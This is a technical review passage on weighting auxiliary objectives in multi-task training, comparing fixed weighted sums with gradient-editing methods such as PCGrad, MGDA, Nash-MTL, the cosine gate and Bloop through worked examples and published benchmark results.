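All three schemes treat the objectives symmetrically, and the one-parameter example shows how this can affect the main objective. The table gives the final θ, with the main loss in brackets, for very small steps from two starting points. These values hold if uncertainty weighting always uses the optimal weights, GradNorm's α is positive, and FAMO solves its problem exactly at each step.

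| Weighting | Start at θ = −20 | Start at θ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss only | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |
| Fixed, λ = 1 | 5 (25) | 5 (25) |
| GradNorm | 4 (36) | 6.7 (11.1) |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0 (100) | 10 (0) |
| FAMO, exact version | 0 (100) | 10 (0) |

GradNorm stops when both losses have fallen to the same fraction of their initial values. From the first starting point, that fraction is 4%. With uncertainty weighting, training from −20 reaches the minimum of the auxiliary loss first. As that loss approaches zero, its weight grows without limit and keeps θ there. The exact version of FAMO stops at the first Pareto-optimal point it reaches, because no step from there improves both losses.

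From θ = 20, the last two schemes do minimize the main loss, but only because training happens to reach that minimum first. None of the three schemes takes into account which loss is the main one.

Real training is less extreme. Losses rarely reach zero, which limits the weights, and FAMO's approximate weights lag behind the exact ones. Still, Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they tried uncertainty weighting on artificial regression tasks. Training started fast but soon deteriorated, as the weights grew too large too quickly while the losses fell.

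### Compromises that no weight reaches

Some Pareto-optimal solutions do not minimize any weighted sum of the losses. Suppose a network can reach only three pairs of main and auxiliary loss: (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). The third pair is Pareto-optimal, since neither of the others is at least as good on both losses. But no choice of weights will select it, because if the weights add to 1, its weighted sum is always 6, while at least one of the other pairs has a sum of 5 or less.

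Weighted sums of the losses cannot miss a balanced solution if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the parameters. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that they can miss one even in a linear network with one shared layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit all the tasks as well as separate linear models could, and any positive weights achieve this. With fewer units, the tasks compete. With a single shared unit, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where surfaces meet, where weighted sums miss it.

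They also found that, with a single shared unit, weighted sums reach the whole front only when the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. For randomly chosen tasks, this becomes very unlikely as the number of tasks grows. In an experiment on predicting three robot-arm torques, 100,000 random weightings gave solutions that mostly favoured one or two of the tasks. Two methods that combine the tasks' gradients differently found balanced solutions that none of these weightings had reached. The theory covers only linear networks with either one shared unit or one fewer shared unit than there are tasks.

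Reinforcement learning may be an exception, at least in principle. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed reward weights miss parts of the front when training language models, so it changes the weights during training. But *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that a common form of the problem, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, becomes convex when a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, so weighted sums reach the entire front. This result assumes that training can find the best of all possible policies, which a network of limited capacity might be unable to represent. Even where weights reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results, so a coarse sweep can miss much of the range.

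Compromises that no weight selects matter less when there is one main objective than in ordinary multi-task learning, because setting λ = 0 always selects the best solution for the main objective alone. They do matter if designers also have a requirement for the auxiliary objective, such as a minimum level of load balance, because the best solution that meets it may be one of those compromises.

### Choosing a weight by its effect on the main objective

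Kendall and colleagues end by asking whether multi-task learning is ill-posed "without a single higher-level goal". A main objective supplies that goal, so designers can train with several values of λ and keep the value that gives the best result on the main objective on held-out data.

Research on training data for large language models takes this approach, where the share of each domain in the training text acts much like a weight on that domain's loss. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits a formula to small training runs with different mixtures, uses it to predict the loss of larger models, and then finds the best mixture for a chosen target domain. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to target domains with little text, where a higher weight means repeating the same text more often. Someone still has to choose the target.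 In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), the best mixture is defined only relative to a set of importance weights, which are inputs to the formula.

Sometimes λ needs little tuning. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) sets it from the ratio of the two losses at the start of training and then keeps it fixed. The auxiliary loss was about equally effective across a 16-fold range of weights. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), the auxiliary loss helped a 4-billion-parameter language model at every weight tried, although tuning the weight separately for each domain would have raised the scores further.

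Newer automatic methods don't necessarily aim for equal progress, but they can still ignore which objective is the main one. *SAW* (2026), a method for training language models on several rewards, gives more weight to rewards that vary a lot relative to their average, because rewards that have nearly converged contribute mostly noise. This improved training on multiple objectives. But if an auxiliary reward still varies after the main one has settled, the method will give the auxiliary one more weight.

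### When the best weight is zero

Under strong negative transfer, any positive weight on the auxiliary loss makes the main result worse. A sweep reveals this only if it includes λ = 0, and automatic weighting schemes are a poor way to discover that the weight should be zero. Kendall and colleagues designed their loss so that no weight would converge to zero, and FAMO's weights are always positive. GradNorm can reduce a weight to near zero, but it does so when a task trains quickly, not when the task harms the main one.

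Lin (2026), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, found a case where removing auxiliary losses helped. In the small language model Lin tested, a controller decides which tokens get a layer's full computation and which get a reduced version. Two auxiliary losses trained the controller on estimates of how much each token would gain from the full computation. Removing both improved the language-modelling loss in all three runs for each of two controller designs, and cut training time by 39%. Lin suspects that the estimates were biased because they assumed full computation in all later layers. Lin tested only one nonzero setting of the loss weights, so smaller positive weights might have done better than removing the losses.

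Setting λ to zero also gives up the result the auxiliary loss was meant to produce. Designers who need that result for its own sake, as they often do with load balancing, have to get it another way, such as by adjusting the router's scores directly, as in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*.

Bohn, Freeman and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback of even a well-chosen positive weight in *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning*: it applies whether or not the gradients conflict. In the one-parameter example, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 also removes most of the auxiliary loss's help in the early steps from θ = −20, when both gradients point the same way.

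## Does editing the gradients beat a tuned weighted sum?

*Gradient surgery* changes the objectives' gradients before the training program combines them, so that they oppose each other less. Unlike a fixed weight, it can act only when the gradients conflict. It usually needs a separate gradient for each objective, which slows training. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether it achieves anything that a weighted sum with a good λ would not.

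### PCGrad

The best-known method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", from Yu and colleagues. With one main and one auxiliary objective, each training step works as follows:

1. Compute both gradients on the shared parameters and take their inner product. If it is zero or positive, add the gradients as usual.
2. If it is negative, replace g_main with g_main − (g_main · g_aux / ‖g_aux‖²) g_aux. This removes the part of the main gradient that points against the auxiliary one.
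3. Edit g_aux in the same way, using the original g_main.
4. Add the two edited gradients and pass the result to the optimizer.

With three or more objectives, the program edits each gradient against all the others in random order.

The gradients from the earlier example, g_main = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−2, 1), have an inner product of −2. Step 2 turns the main gradient into (0.2, 0.4), and step 3 turns the auxiliary gradient into (0, 1). Their sum is (0.2, 1.4). A small descent step of size η along this sum lowers the main loss by about 0.2η and the auxiliary loss by about η. The same step along the unedited sum, (−1, 1), would raise the main loss by about η.

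PCGrad looks less impressive next to training on the main loss alone, which would have lowered it by η. In general, when two gradients conflict, PCGrad keeps only a fraction sin²φ of the main objective's first-order progress, where φ is the angle between them. Here that fraction is one fifth, and it does not depend on λ. If designers multiply the auxiliary loss by 0.01, a PCGrad step still lowers the main loss by only 0.2η, while a step on the plain weighted sum lowers it by 0.98η. For this pair of gradients, PCGrad does more for the main loss than a plain sum only when λ is above 0.4. The culprit is step 2, which edits the main gradient to protect the auxiliary objective however little weight that objective has. (Editing only the auxiliary gradient would avoid this.)

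Yu and colleagues proved that, with two convex losses and a step size of at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. Here L bounds how quickly the gradient of the summed loss can change. When the gradients are exactly opposed, each projection removes a whole gradient, so the update is zero and training stops. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy and almost never exactly opposed.

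With only one parameter, however, conflicting gradients are always exactly opposed. In the earlier one-parameter example, PCGrad with very small steps from θ = −20 stops at about θ = 0, where the gradients begin to conflict. The main loss there is 100, compared with 25 for the plain sum.

According to a second theorem, one PCGrad step reaches a lower combined loss than one plain step if the "tragic triad" is pronounced enough and the learning rate is large enough. The learning rate must be at least 2/L, twice the maximum that the convergence theorem allows. At that rate, the plain step overshoots so far that it no longer lowers the combined loss, so a smaller learning rate might have helped too.

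### MGDA, CAGrad and Nash-MTL

**MGDA**, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, comes from Jean-Antoine Désidéri (2012), and Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks in 2018. It considers every weighted average of the gradients (their *convex hull*) and uses the shortest one for the update. For the pair above, the averages lie on the line from (1, 0) to (−2, 1), and the shortest is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3). This update lowers both losses by 0.1η. The exact version of FAMO applies the same rule to the gradients of the log losses.

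MGDA is guaranteed to converge to a *Pareto-stationary* point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero and no direction improves every loss to first order. There are usually many such points, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts.

**CAGrad**, or conflict-averse gradient descent, is an attempt by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, to remove that dependence. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and looks nearby for the direction d that does most for the worst-off objective:

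maximize min_i (g_i · d), subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

At c = 0 this is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows it approaches MGDA. Liu and colleagues proved that for any c below 1, training converges to a stationary point of the average loss, but this doesn't guarantee that every objective improves at each step. With c = 0.4, the direction for the example pair is about (−0.22, 0.5), which still raises the main loss, though by less than half as much as the average gradient would.

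**Nash-MTL**, from Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treats the objectives as parties to a bargain over each step. A party's payoff is the first-order improvement in its own loss, g_i · d. If the parties cannot agree, the parameters stay where they are. John Nash showed that only one solution to such a bargain satisfies four conditions, among them *symmetry* (it does not matter which party is which) and invariance to the scale of the payoffs. That solution maximizes the product of the payoffs, so the program looks for the d of limited length that maximizes

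Σ log(g_i · d).

The answer is a weighted sum of the gradients, d = Σ α_i g_i, in which each weight α_i equals 1/(g_i · d). An objective that would otherwise gain little gets a larger weight. With two objectives, this amounts to dividing each gradient by its length and adding the results. If the losses are smooth and the steps suitably small, Navon and colleagues proved that every loss falls steadily towards its value at a Pareto-stationary point, which is Pareto-optimal if the losses are convex. (The proof also assumes that the gradients are linearly independent until training gets there.)

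Each of these directions is a weighted sum of the two original gradients, so some value of λ would have produced it without any editing. The table gives that λ for the example pair. The changes in loss are multiples of η. Only their signs and ratios can be compared between rows, because the methods take steps of different lengths.

| Method | Direction | Fall in main loss | Fall in auxiliary loss | Equivalent λ |
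|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss only | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (−0.22, 0.5) | −0.22 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.32, 1.38) | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

With one main and one auxiliary objective, each of these methods amounts to choosing a new λ at every step. They can beat a tuned weighted sum only if varying λ works better than keeping it at a good constant value, and if their rule for varying it suits the main objective.

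### Protecting an objective that doesn't matter for itself

Requiring that no loss rise makes sense when every task matters, but it lets an auxiliary objective block progress on the main one. In the one-parameter example, MGDA and Nash-MTL, like PCGrad, stop at about θ = 0 when they start from −20, because any further progress on the main loss would raise the auxiliary loss. CAGrad with c below 1 continues to θ = 5, the minimum of the average loss. That is better for the main objective, but no better than a plain sum with equal weights.

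Designers cannot easily weaken the veto by scaling down the auxiliary loss. Nash-MTL's update does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, so multiplying the auxiliary loss by 0.01 changes nothing. In MGDA, scaling the loss down can strengthen the auxiliary objective's influence. If the auxiliary gradient in the table were a tenth as long, the equivalent λ on the original loss would rise from 0.43 to 0.48, because the shortest weighted average puts more weight on the shorter gradient. Implementations often rescale the gradients first, which removes this problem but also cancels the designers' weight. Among the gradient-editing methods in the table, only CAGrad with c below 1 still ends nearer the main objective's minimum when λ is smaller.

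In *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023) argue that Nash-MTL, which several of them had helped develop, should drop its symmetry condition because auxiliary tasks are there to support the main task. Their method, AuxiNash, gives the objectives unequal bargaining power and learns how much each should have from the main task's loss.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much the veto can hurt the main task, which was to classify small photographs from only 500 labelled examples. Two auxiliary losses used the unlabelled photographs. With existing weights for the auxiliary losses, accuracy was 67.05%. Adding PCGrad raised it to 67.49% and adding CAGrad raised it to 68.25%, but adding MGDA lowered it to 49.27%. With 2,000 labels, accuracy was still only 60.78% with MGDA, compared with 81.35% without it. They observe that MGDA largely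 ignored the main task. PCGrad's gain at 500 labels was smaller than the variation between its runs, so only CAGrad showed a clear benefit here.

### The original results

The early papers reported much larger gains when performance on all tasks counted. Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or opening a window. An agent trained with PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in MT10 and about 70% of the 50 tasks in MT50. With ordinary joint training, the agent solved fewer than half the tasks in either set. Agents trained separately on each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. Changing only the gradients' lengths or only the step's direction worked less well than changing both.

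CAGrad and then Nash-MTL improved on these results. The table below combines figures from Navon and colleagues. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes with three tasks, and Cityscapes contains street scenes, with two tasks used here. For both, the table shows the average drop in performance relative to a separate network for each task, so lower is better and a negative number is a gain. For MT10, it shows the success rate.

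| Method | NYUv2 | Cityscapes | MT10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Plain sum | 5.59% | 22.60% | 0.49 |
| MGDA | 1.38% | 44.14% | – |
| PCGrad | 3.97% | 18.29% | 0.72 |
| CAGrad | 0.20% | 11.64% | 0.83 |
| Nash-MTL | −4.04% | 6.82% | 0.91 |

On MT10, Nash-MTL took 40.7 seconds per training episode, compared with 7.3 for the plain sum. Recomputing its weights once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds and still gave a success rate of 0.87.

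One baseline in the same paper already suggested that much of the methods' benefit may have come from correcting badly scaled losses rather than from resolving gradient conflict. On the 11 molecular properties later used to test FAMO, the average drop was 177.6% with a plain sum and 62.0% with Nash-MTL. Summing the logarithms of the losses, which removes differences in their scale but ignores gradient conflict, reduced the drop to 77.8%. PCGrad (125.7%), MGDA (120.5%) and CAGrad (112.8%) all did worse than this baseline.

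### Two studies with stronger baselines

In 2022 two groups asked whether the plain sums in these comparisons had been strong enough baselines. In their paper *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues kept all the weights at 1 and improved the training with standard measures against overfitting: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training; weight decay, which penalizes large parameters; and early stopping. They tuned the special optimizers in the same way and repeated each experiment several times.

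The supervised tests used Multi-MNIST (two overlapping handwritten digits), CelebA (40 facial attributes) and Cityscapes. None of the five alternatives tested, including MGDA and PCGrad, consistently beat the plain sum on any of them. On CelebA, the average error was 9.1% with the plain sum, 9.07% with PCGrad and 9.78% with MGDA, and PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data.

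Kurin and colleagues also repeated the robot experiments, where PCGrad's advantage had been largest. They gave the agent a larger memory of past experience, added weight decay, and normalized the rewards when the agent sampled them from that memory. With these changes, the plain sum did about as well as PCGrad on MT10. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on MT50, but the difference was not significant. A run on MT50 took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. They suspect that the plain sum did so poorly in the original PCGrad paper because the rewards there were not on a common scale.

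Kurin and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the special optimizers act as regularizers. When they removed dropout and weight decay on CelebA, the plain sum quickly drove the training losses towards their minimum and then overfitted, which suggests that conflict was not preventing optimization. The other methods overfitted later, much as a plain sum with weight decay did. One reason could be that MGDA, and PCGrad with two tasks, can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall, which resembles early stopping. Another could be that PCGrad's random ordering of tasks adds noise when there are more than two. If this explanation is right, gradient surgery does much the same job as dropout but takes more computation.

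Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights instead. In their main experiments, they trained a model to translate English into French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian). They chose a small model so that the languages would compete for capacity and there would be a problem for the special optimizers to fix. For the weighted sum, they trained 54 models per language pair, combining nine shares of French in the training data, from 10% to 90%, with six learning rates. They tuned the learning rate in the same way for MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm and two other methods.

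For French with Chinese, every special optimizer landed on the trade-off curve already traced by the weighted sums, so none improved on it. In most runs, the optimizers' weights barely changed during training, so they were effectively fixed. The results for German were similar. Romanian had only about 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French, and one unequal weighting was best for both languages. The special optimizers used nearly equal weights and generalized significantly worse.

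Training a larger model was also a better use of the extra computation that MGDA requires. The MGDA model, with 120 million parameters, trained at 4.8 steps per second. A deeper model with 187 million parameters, using a weighted sum, trained at 5.5 steps per second and improved translation into both languages.

Xin and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines. The published CelebA error rates they collected ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for weighted sums and from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA. The original PCGrad paper reported 8.69% for PCGrad and 8.95% for MGDA, a difference of 0.26 points. In Xin and colleagues' own runs, the weighted sum's validation and test errors differed by half a point (8.73% and 9.23%). In a simulated search over just three learning rates, the choice of grid changed the result six to seven times as much as the random seed did, so repeating a run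 with new seeds is not enough to show that a gain is real.

The two studies disagree about equal weights. Kurin and colleagues found them good enough on Cityscapes, although one loss was about ten times as large as the other. In Xin and colleagues' runs, most of the best trade-offs gave the larger loss less than a fifth of the weight. Kurin and colleagues picked a separate checkpoint for each metric, which may have hidden some of the harm from equal weights. Xin and colleagues' result is more useful for a main and an auxiliary objective. If a method reaches only trade-offs that fixed weights can also reach, then the fixed weights that give the lowest main loss do at least as well on the main objective as the method can.

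### The case for gradient surgery after 2022

Hu and colleagues gave the most direct theoretical reply by proving that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions, which answered a question Xin and colleagues had left open. They do not dispute the translation results, but they argue that the usual theory behind weighted sums assumes convex losses and so cannot explain why those sums work so well in neural networks. They do not endorse MGDA or any other particular method.

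Missing the balanced solutions matters less when there is only one main objective. For designers who do need balance, Hu and colleagues also offer a way to get it without gradient surgery, which is to train two networks and choose between them at random for each input. In the earlier example of a compromise that no weight reaches, with losses of (6, 6), using the networks with losses of (0, 10) and (10, 0) half the time each gives average losses of (5, 5), which is better on both. (It does mean keeping two networks.)

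A stronger reply is that neither 2022 study tested CAGrad or Nash-MTL, the methods with the best published results. Shamsian and colleagues later tested both with one task designated as the main one. On a three-task version of Cityscapes, a network trained only to label pixels scored 48.64. Adding the other two tasks with equal weights cut this to 37.66. PCGrad and CAGrad recovered less than two points of that drop, but Nash-MTL reached 51.14 and AuxiNash 52.52, both better than training on the main task alone. When the main task was to classify photographs using 5,000 labeled examples, accuracy was 79.31% without auxiliary tasks, 83.17% with a plain sum, 82.71% with PCGrad and 86.69% with Nash-MTL.

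This is the best evidence here that gradient surgery can help a main objective, even though the method treats all objectives alike. Equal treatment may still have helped, because an auxiliary loss with a much larger gradient would otherwise dominate. But the plain sum gave every loss a weight of 1. A smaller auxiliary weight would probably have reduced the 11-point drop, and the comparison does not show how much of Nash-MTL's advantage would remain after tuning the weights. The benefit also depended on the task. In classifying spoken digits from 500 examples, PCGrad, CAGrad and Nash-MTL all scored 95.7%, slightly below the 95.8% from training on the main task alone.

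The remaining argument for gradient surgery is that searching for weights takes too much compute, which is less of a problem when there is only one λ to tune. In *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025), a PCGrad step on a large driving dataset took 2.6 times as long as a weighted-sum step, so one PCGrad run took as long as trying two or three values of λ.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

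Papers still often introduce new methods without comparing them to a tuned weighted sum. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025), for example, introduces ConicGrad and reports an average gain of 5.13% over separate networks on one benchmark, but its weighted-sum baseline gives every loss the same weight. On MT10 that baseline scores 0.49, the same as in the 2021 CAGrad paper, even though Kurin and colleagues had since shown that better reward normalization and regularization could close the gap with gradient-editing methods.

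Default settings cause a similar problem in *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026), which compares its own method with seven others on writing chest X-ray reports. Most of the seven brought small improvements, but one that strictly enforces Pareto-style updates across the whole network collapsed, with an average clinical score of 0.076. The paper attributes the small gains of methods such as GradNorm and FAMO to the fact that they can't change the direction of individual gradients. But all seven ran with default hyperparameters, so poor tuning could also be responsible.

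Training incompatible objectives separately may improve performance more than editing their gradients. In *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), training robot tasks in groups whose members helped each other raised the average success rate on Meta-World by 21% compared with multi-task optimizers. With one main and one auxiliary objective, the equivalent is to include λ = 0, which drops the auxiliary objective, when searching for the best weight.

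In the most direct recent test, Yang and colleagues compared about ten special optimizers, including FairGrad, a newer relative of Nash-MTL, with equal weights and with the best of 20 searched weightings. They ran the comparison on NYUv2, on a three-task version of Cityscapes, and on NuScenes, a driving dataset where one run took 156 hours. The table shows the average drop relative to separate networks, so negative numbers are again gains.

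| Method | NuScenes | Cityscapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14% | 10.62% | 0.97% |
| Best searched weights | −0.44% | −1.42% | −6.73% |
| PCGrad | 4.41% | 10.07% | −1.04% |
| MGDA | 5.57% | 22.88% | 0.11% |
| FAMO | 2.87% | −0.92% | −1.73% |
| FairGrad | 0.67% | 0.65% | −6.35% |

Searched weights had the best average on all three datasets. Equal weights were far behind on Cityscapes and NYUv2, which supports Xin and colleagues' view that the weights matter and counts against relying on a plain sum. The smaller margins are less reliable, because taking the best of 20 results favours the searched weights, and FairGrad came within 0.4 points of them on NYUv2. However, Yang and colleagues' method, AutoScale, also came close to the searched results without 20 runs. It estimates weights during the first fifth of training and then fixes them. Its best version averaged −0.37%,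 −0.03% and −5.67% on the three datasets.

These averages count every task equally, so they can hide what happened to any one of them. On NuScenes, the score for detecting objects was 0.693 with a separate network and 0.699 with equal weights, but 0.671 with PCGrad and 0.647 with MGDA. If detection were the main objective, equal weights would have helped it slightly, while PCGrad and MGDA would have hurt it. On Cityscapes, MGDA scored higher on pixel labelling (67.29) than a separate network (66.73) or the searched weights (66.27), though it did badly on another task. But the search chose its weights for the average over all three tasks, and weights chosen for pixel labelling alone might have matched or beaten MGDA.

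## How can training give the main objective priority?

PCGrad edits the main gradient to protect the auxiliary objective. If only the main objective matters, a method can edit just the auxiliary gradient. It can drop the auxiliary gradient whenever the two conflict, or always keep only the part perpendicular to the main gradient.

### Dropping the auxiliary gradient when it conflicts

Du and colleagues took the first approach, a *cosine gate*. Each training step works as follows:

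1. Compute the gradients of both losses, and update each objective's own parameters, φ_main and φ_aux, as usual.
2. Take the cosine between the two gradients on the shared parameters θ.
3. If the cosine is zero or positive, update θ with g_main + g_aux. If it is negative, update θ with g_main alone.

For the earlier pair, g_main = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−2, 1), the cosine is −0.89, so the gate drops g_aux and the update is (1, 0). A step of size η lowers the main loss by about η and raises the auxiliary loss by about 2η. Unlike PCGrad or MGDA, the gate does not alter the main gradient to avoid raising the auxiliary loss.

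The gate works well in the one-parameter example. Starting from θ = −20 with a step size of 0.01, the program adds both gradients for the first 40 steps, until θ passes 0, and then follows only the main gradient toward θ = 10. After 50 steps, the main loss is 65 with the gate, 68 with the plain sum, and 119 with the main gradient alone. With the gate, the main loss eventually falls to zero.

Du and colleagues prove that a close variant, which multiplies the auxiliary gradient by max(0, cos φ), converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough. The inner product of the update with g_main is ‖g_main‖² plus a term that cannot be negative, so every sufficiently small step lowers the main loss until g_main is zero. Strictly, this argument shows convergence to a critical point, which could also be a saddle point. The auxiliary update need not be the gradient of any loss,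 which is useful in reinforcement learning, where some update rules are not gradients.

The proof does not guarantee speed. Du and colleagues construct a main loss that is a bowl on one side and flattens into a plateau on the other, with an auxiliary loss that pulls towards the plateau. The gate lets the auxiliary gradient through because the main loss is still falling, and training then moves slowly across the plateau. The proof also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the cosine from small batches. Du and colleagues used the on/off version in most of their experiments because it needs only the sign of the cosine, which is easier to estimate than its value.

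Even the sign of the cosine can take a long time to become useful. In one experiment, the main task was to tell one class of ImageNet photographs from all the others, and the auxiliary task was to do the same for a second class. The cosine was higher for similar pairs of classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. With similar pairs, the gate gave an early boost over training on the main task alone. With dissimilar pairs, the plain sum did worse than the main task alone throughout training, and the gate removed this harm only from about step 15,000. Du and colleagues suggest that noisy cosine estimates are one reason for the delay.

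In another experiment, the gate did not always remove the harm. The main task was to recognize handwritten digits, and the auxiliary task was to recognize the same digits after a rotation. At 45 degrees, the error was 2.15% for the main task alone, 2.36% for the plain sum and 2.10% for the gate. At 135 degrees, the figures were 2.11%, 2.50% and 2.37%, so the gate prevented only about a third of the negative transfer. Convergence on the training loss does not guarantee equally good performance on new examples. The plain sum used λ = 1 in both image experiments, so a smaller fixed weight might have matched the gate.

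In a reinforcement-learning experiment, Du and colleagues trained a "teacher" agent in small grid worlds with rewards of 5 and 10 points, removed the 10-point rewards, and trained a new agent using imitation of the teacher as an auxiliary objective. The teacher's navigation skills were still useful, but it often headed for rewards that no longer existed. After 10,000 steps, the new agent averaged slightly more than 1 point without the teacher, about 1 point with a plain sum of the two objectives, and about 3 points with the gate. But when the world was left unchanged, so that the teacher was right everywhere, the plain sum did better than the gate, because noise in the gradients caused the gate to discard useful gradients from the imitation objective.

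For the Atari game Breakout, they therefore smoothed the cosine heavily, using a running average to which each new measurement contributed 0.1%. The auxiliary loss trained the agent to imitate a half-trained teacher. With a fixed weight on that loss, the agent learned quickly but levelled off below an agent trained on the game's reward alone. With the smoothed gate, it learned quickly and kept improving after the imitation loss switched off.

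### Keeping only the part at right angles

A gate discards the whole auxiliary gradient during a conflict, including any part that would not have affected the main loss. Bloop, a method from Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, keeps that part. It follows the direction

d = g_main + λ (g_aux − (g_aux · g_main / ‖g_main‖²) g_main).

The term in the outer brackets is the auxiliary gradient without its component along the main gradient. For the example pair, this term is (0, 1), so with λ = 1 the direction is (1, 1). The main loss falls by η, as it would without the auxiliary objective, and the auxiliary loss rises by η, half as much as with the gate. With λ = 3, the direction is (1, 3) and both losses fall by η. To first order, λ does not affect the main loss.

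The drawback of this protection is that Bloop also removes any component of the auxiliary gradient that would have helped lower the main loss. If the auxiliary gradient were (2, 1), the gate would follow (3, 1) and lower the main loss three times as fast as Bloop, which would again follow (1, 1). In the one-parameter example, no direction is at right angles to the main gradient, so Bloop trains only on the main loss.

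That makes the gate a better fit for an auxiliary loss that exists only to help the main one. Hsieh and colleagues are more interested in the case where designers also want to reduce the auxiliary loss for its own sake. Large networks usually have many parameter settings that minimize the main loss, and Bloop is designed to find the one with the lowest auxiliary loss.

The Bloop paper gives an example with a main loss of ½a² and an auxiliary loss of ½((a − 1)² + b²). The main loss does not depend on b, so the auxiliary loss can determine b without affecting it. Minimizing a weighted sum, with weight λ on the auxiliary loss, gives b = 0 and a = λ/(1 + λ). This a approaches its best value of 0 only as λ goes to zero, and a small λ makes b converge very slowly. Bloop follows the direction (a, λb), which leads to a = b = 0 for any positive λ, and at λ = 1 both parameters converge at the same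 speed.

The projection can become almost useless when gradients come from small batches. If the measured main gradient is mostly noise, it points in a nearly random direction. In a network with n parameters, projecting against a random direction removes on average only 1/n of the auxiliary gradient, or a millionth for a million parameters. The resulting update is nearly a plain weighted sum, and the conflict remains. Hsieh and colleagues think this is why PCGrad behaved almost exactly like a weighted sum in all their experiments. It may also help explain why Xin and colleagues found that special optimizers reached the same trade-off curve as weighted sums.

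Bloop's remedy is to project against a moving average of the main gradient, which the program updates at each step by

ḡ ← (1 − ρ) ḡ + ρ g_main.

Most experiments used ρ = 0.01, which averages over roughly the last hundred batches. Bloop uses this average only for the projection, and the first term of d is still the current batch's main gradient. In a language-modelling test, the average was so noisy at ρ = 0.9 that Bloop behaved like a weighted sum. At ρ = 0.001 it was so out of date that both losses were worse.

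Hsieh and colleagues compared Bloop with weighted sums over a wide range of λ. They trained a small language model on 30 million examples of web text for the main objective and 20,000 examples of news text for the auxiliary one. They also trained a model to translate English into German, using 36 million sentence pairs of mixed quality and 10,000 higher-quality pairs. Bloop gave clearly better trade-offs than weighted sums in both cases, on new text as well as on the training data. It requires only two more inner products per step than an ordinary weighted sum.

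This is better evidence for gradient surgery than a comparison with equal weights. However, every run used optimizer settings that worked well for the main loss alone, whereas Xin and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method. And when Hsieh and colleagues trained one network to classify two collections of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the losses hardly conflicted and all the methods did about equally well.

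### How small steps can still do harm

Both the gate and the projection protect the main loss only to first order. With Bloop, one step changes the main loss on average by about

−η‖g_main‖² − ηλ (u · g_main) + (η²/2) dᵀHd,

where u is the projected auxiliary gradient, g_main is the true main gradient, and H is again the main loss's matrix of second derivatives. If the moving average were exact, the middle term would be zero. In practice the average is noisy and slightly out of date, so some conflict gets through.

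Neither method removes the last term, the effect of curvature. In the earlier example with a main loss of x + 2y², the gradients are already at right angles, so the gate and Bloop both leave the harmful step unchanged.

Noise and curvature matter most late in training, because the first term shrinks with the square of the main gradient as the main loss approaches its minimum, while u can stay large. Hsieh and colleagues prove that Bloop still converges on the main loss if the step size shrinks as the run gets longer and ρ shrinks more slowly than the step size. With a fixed step size η, and under an extra condition on the shape of the loss, they prove only that the main loss ends within a margin of its minimum proportional to η^(1/3). Halving the step size therefore reduces the guaranteed margin by only about a fifth.

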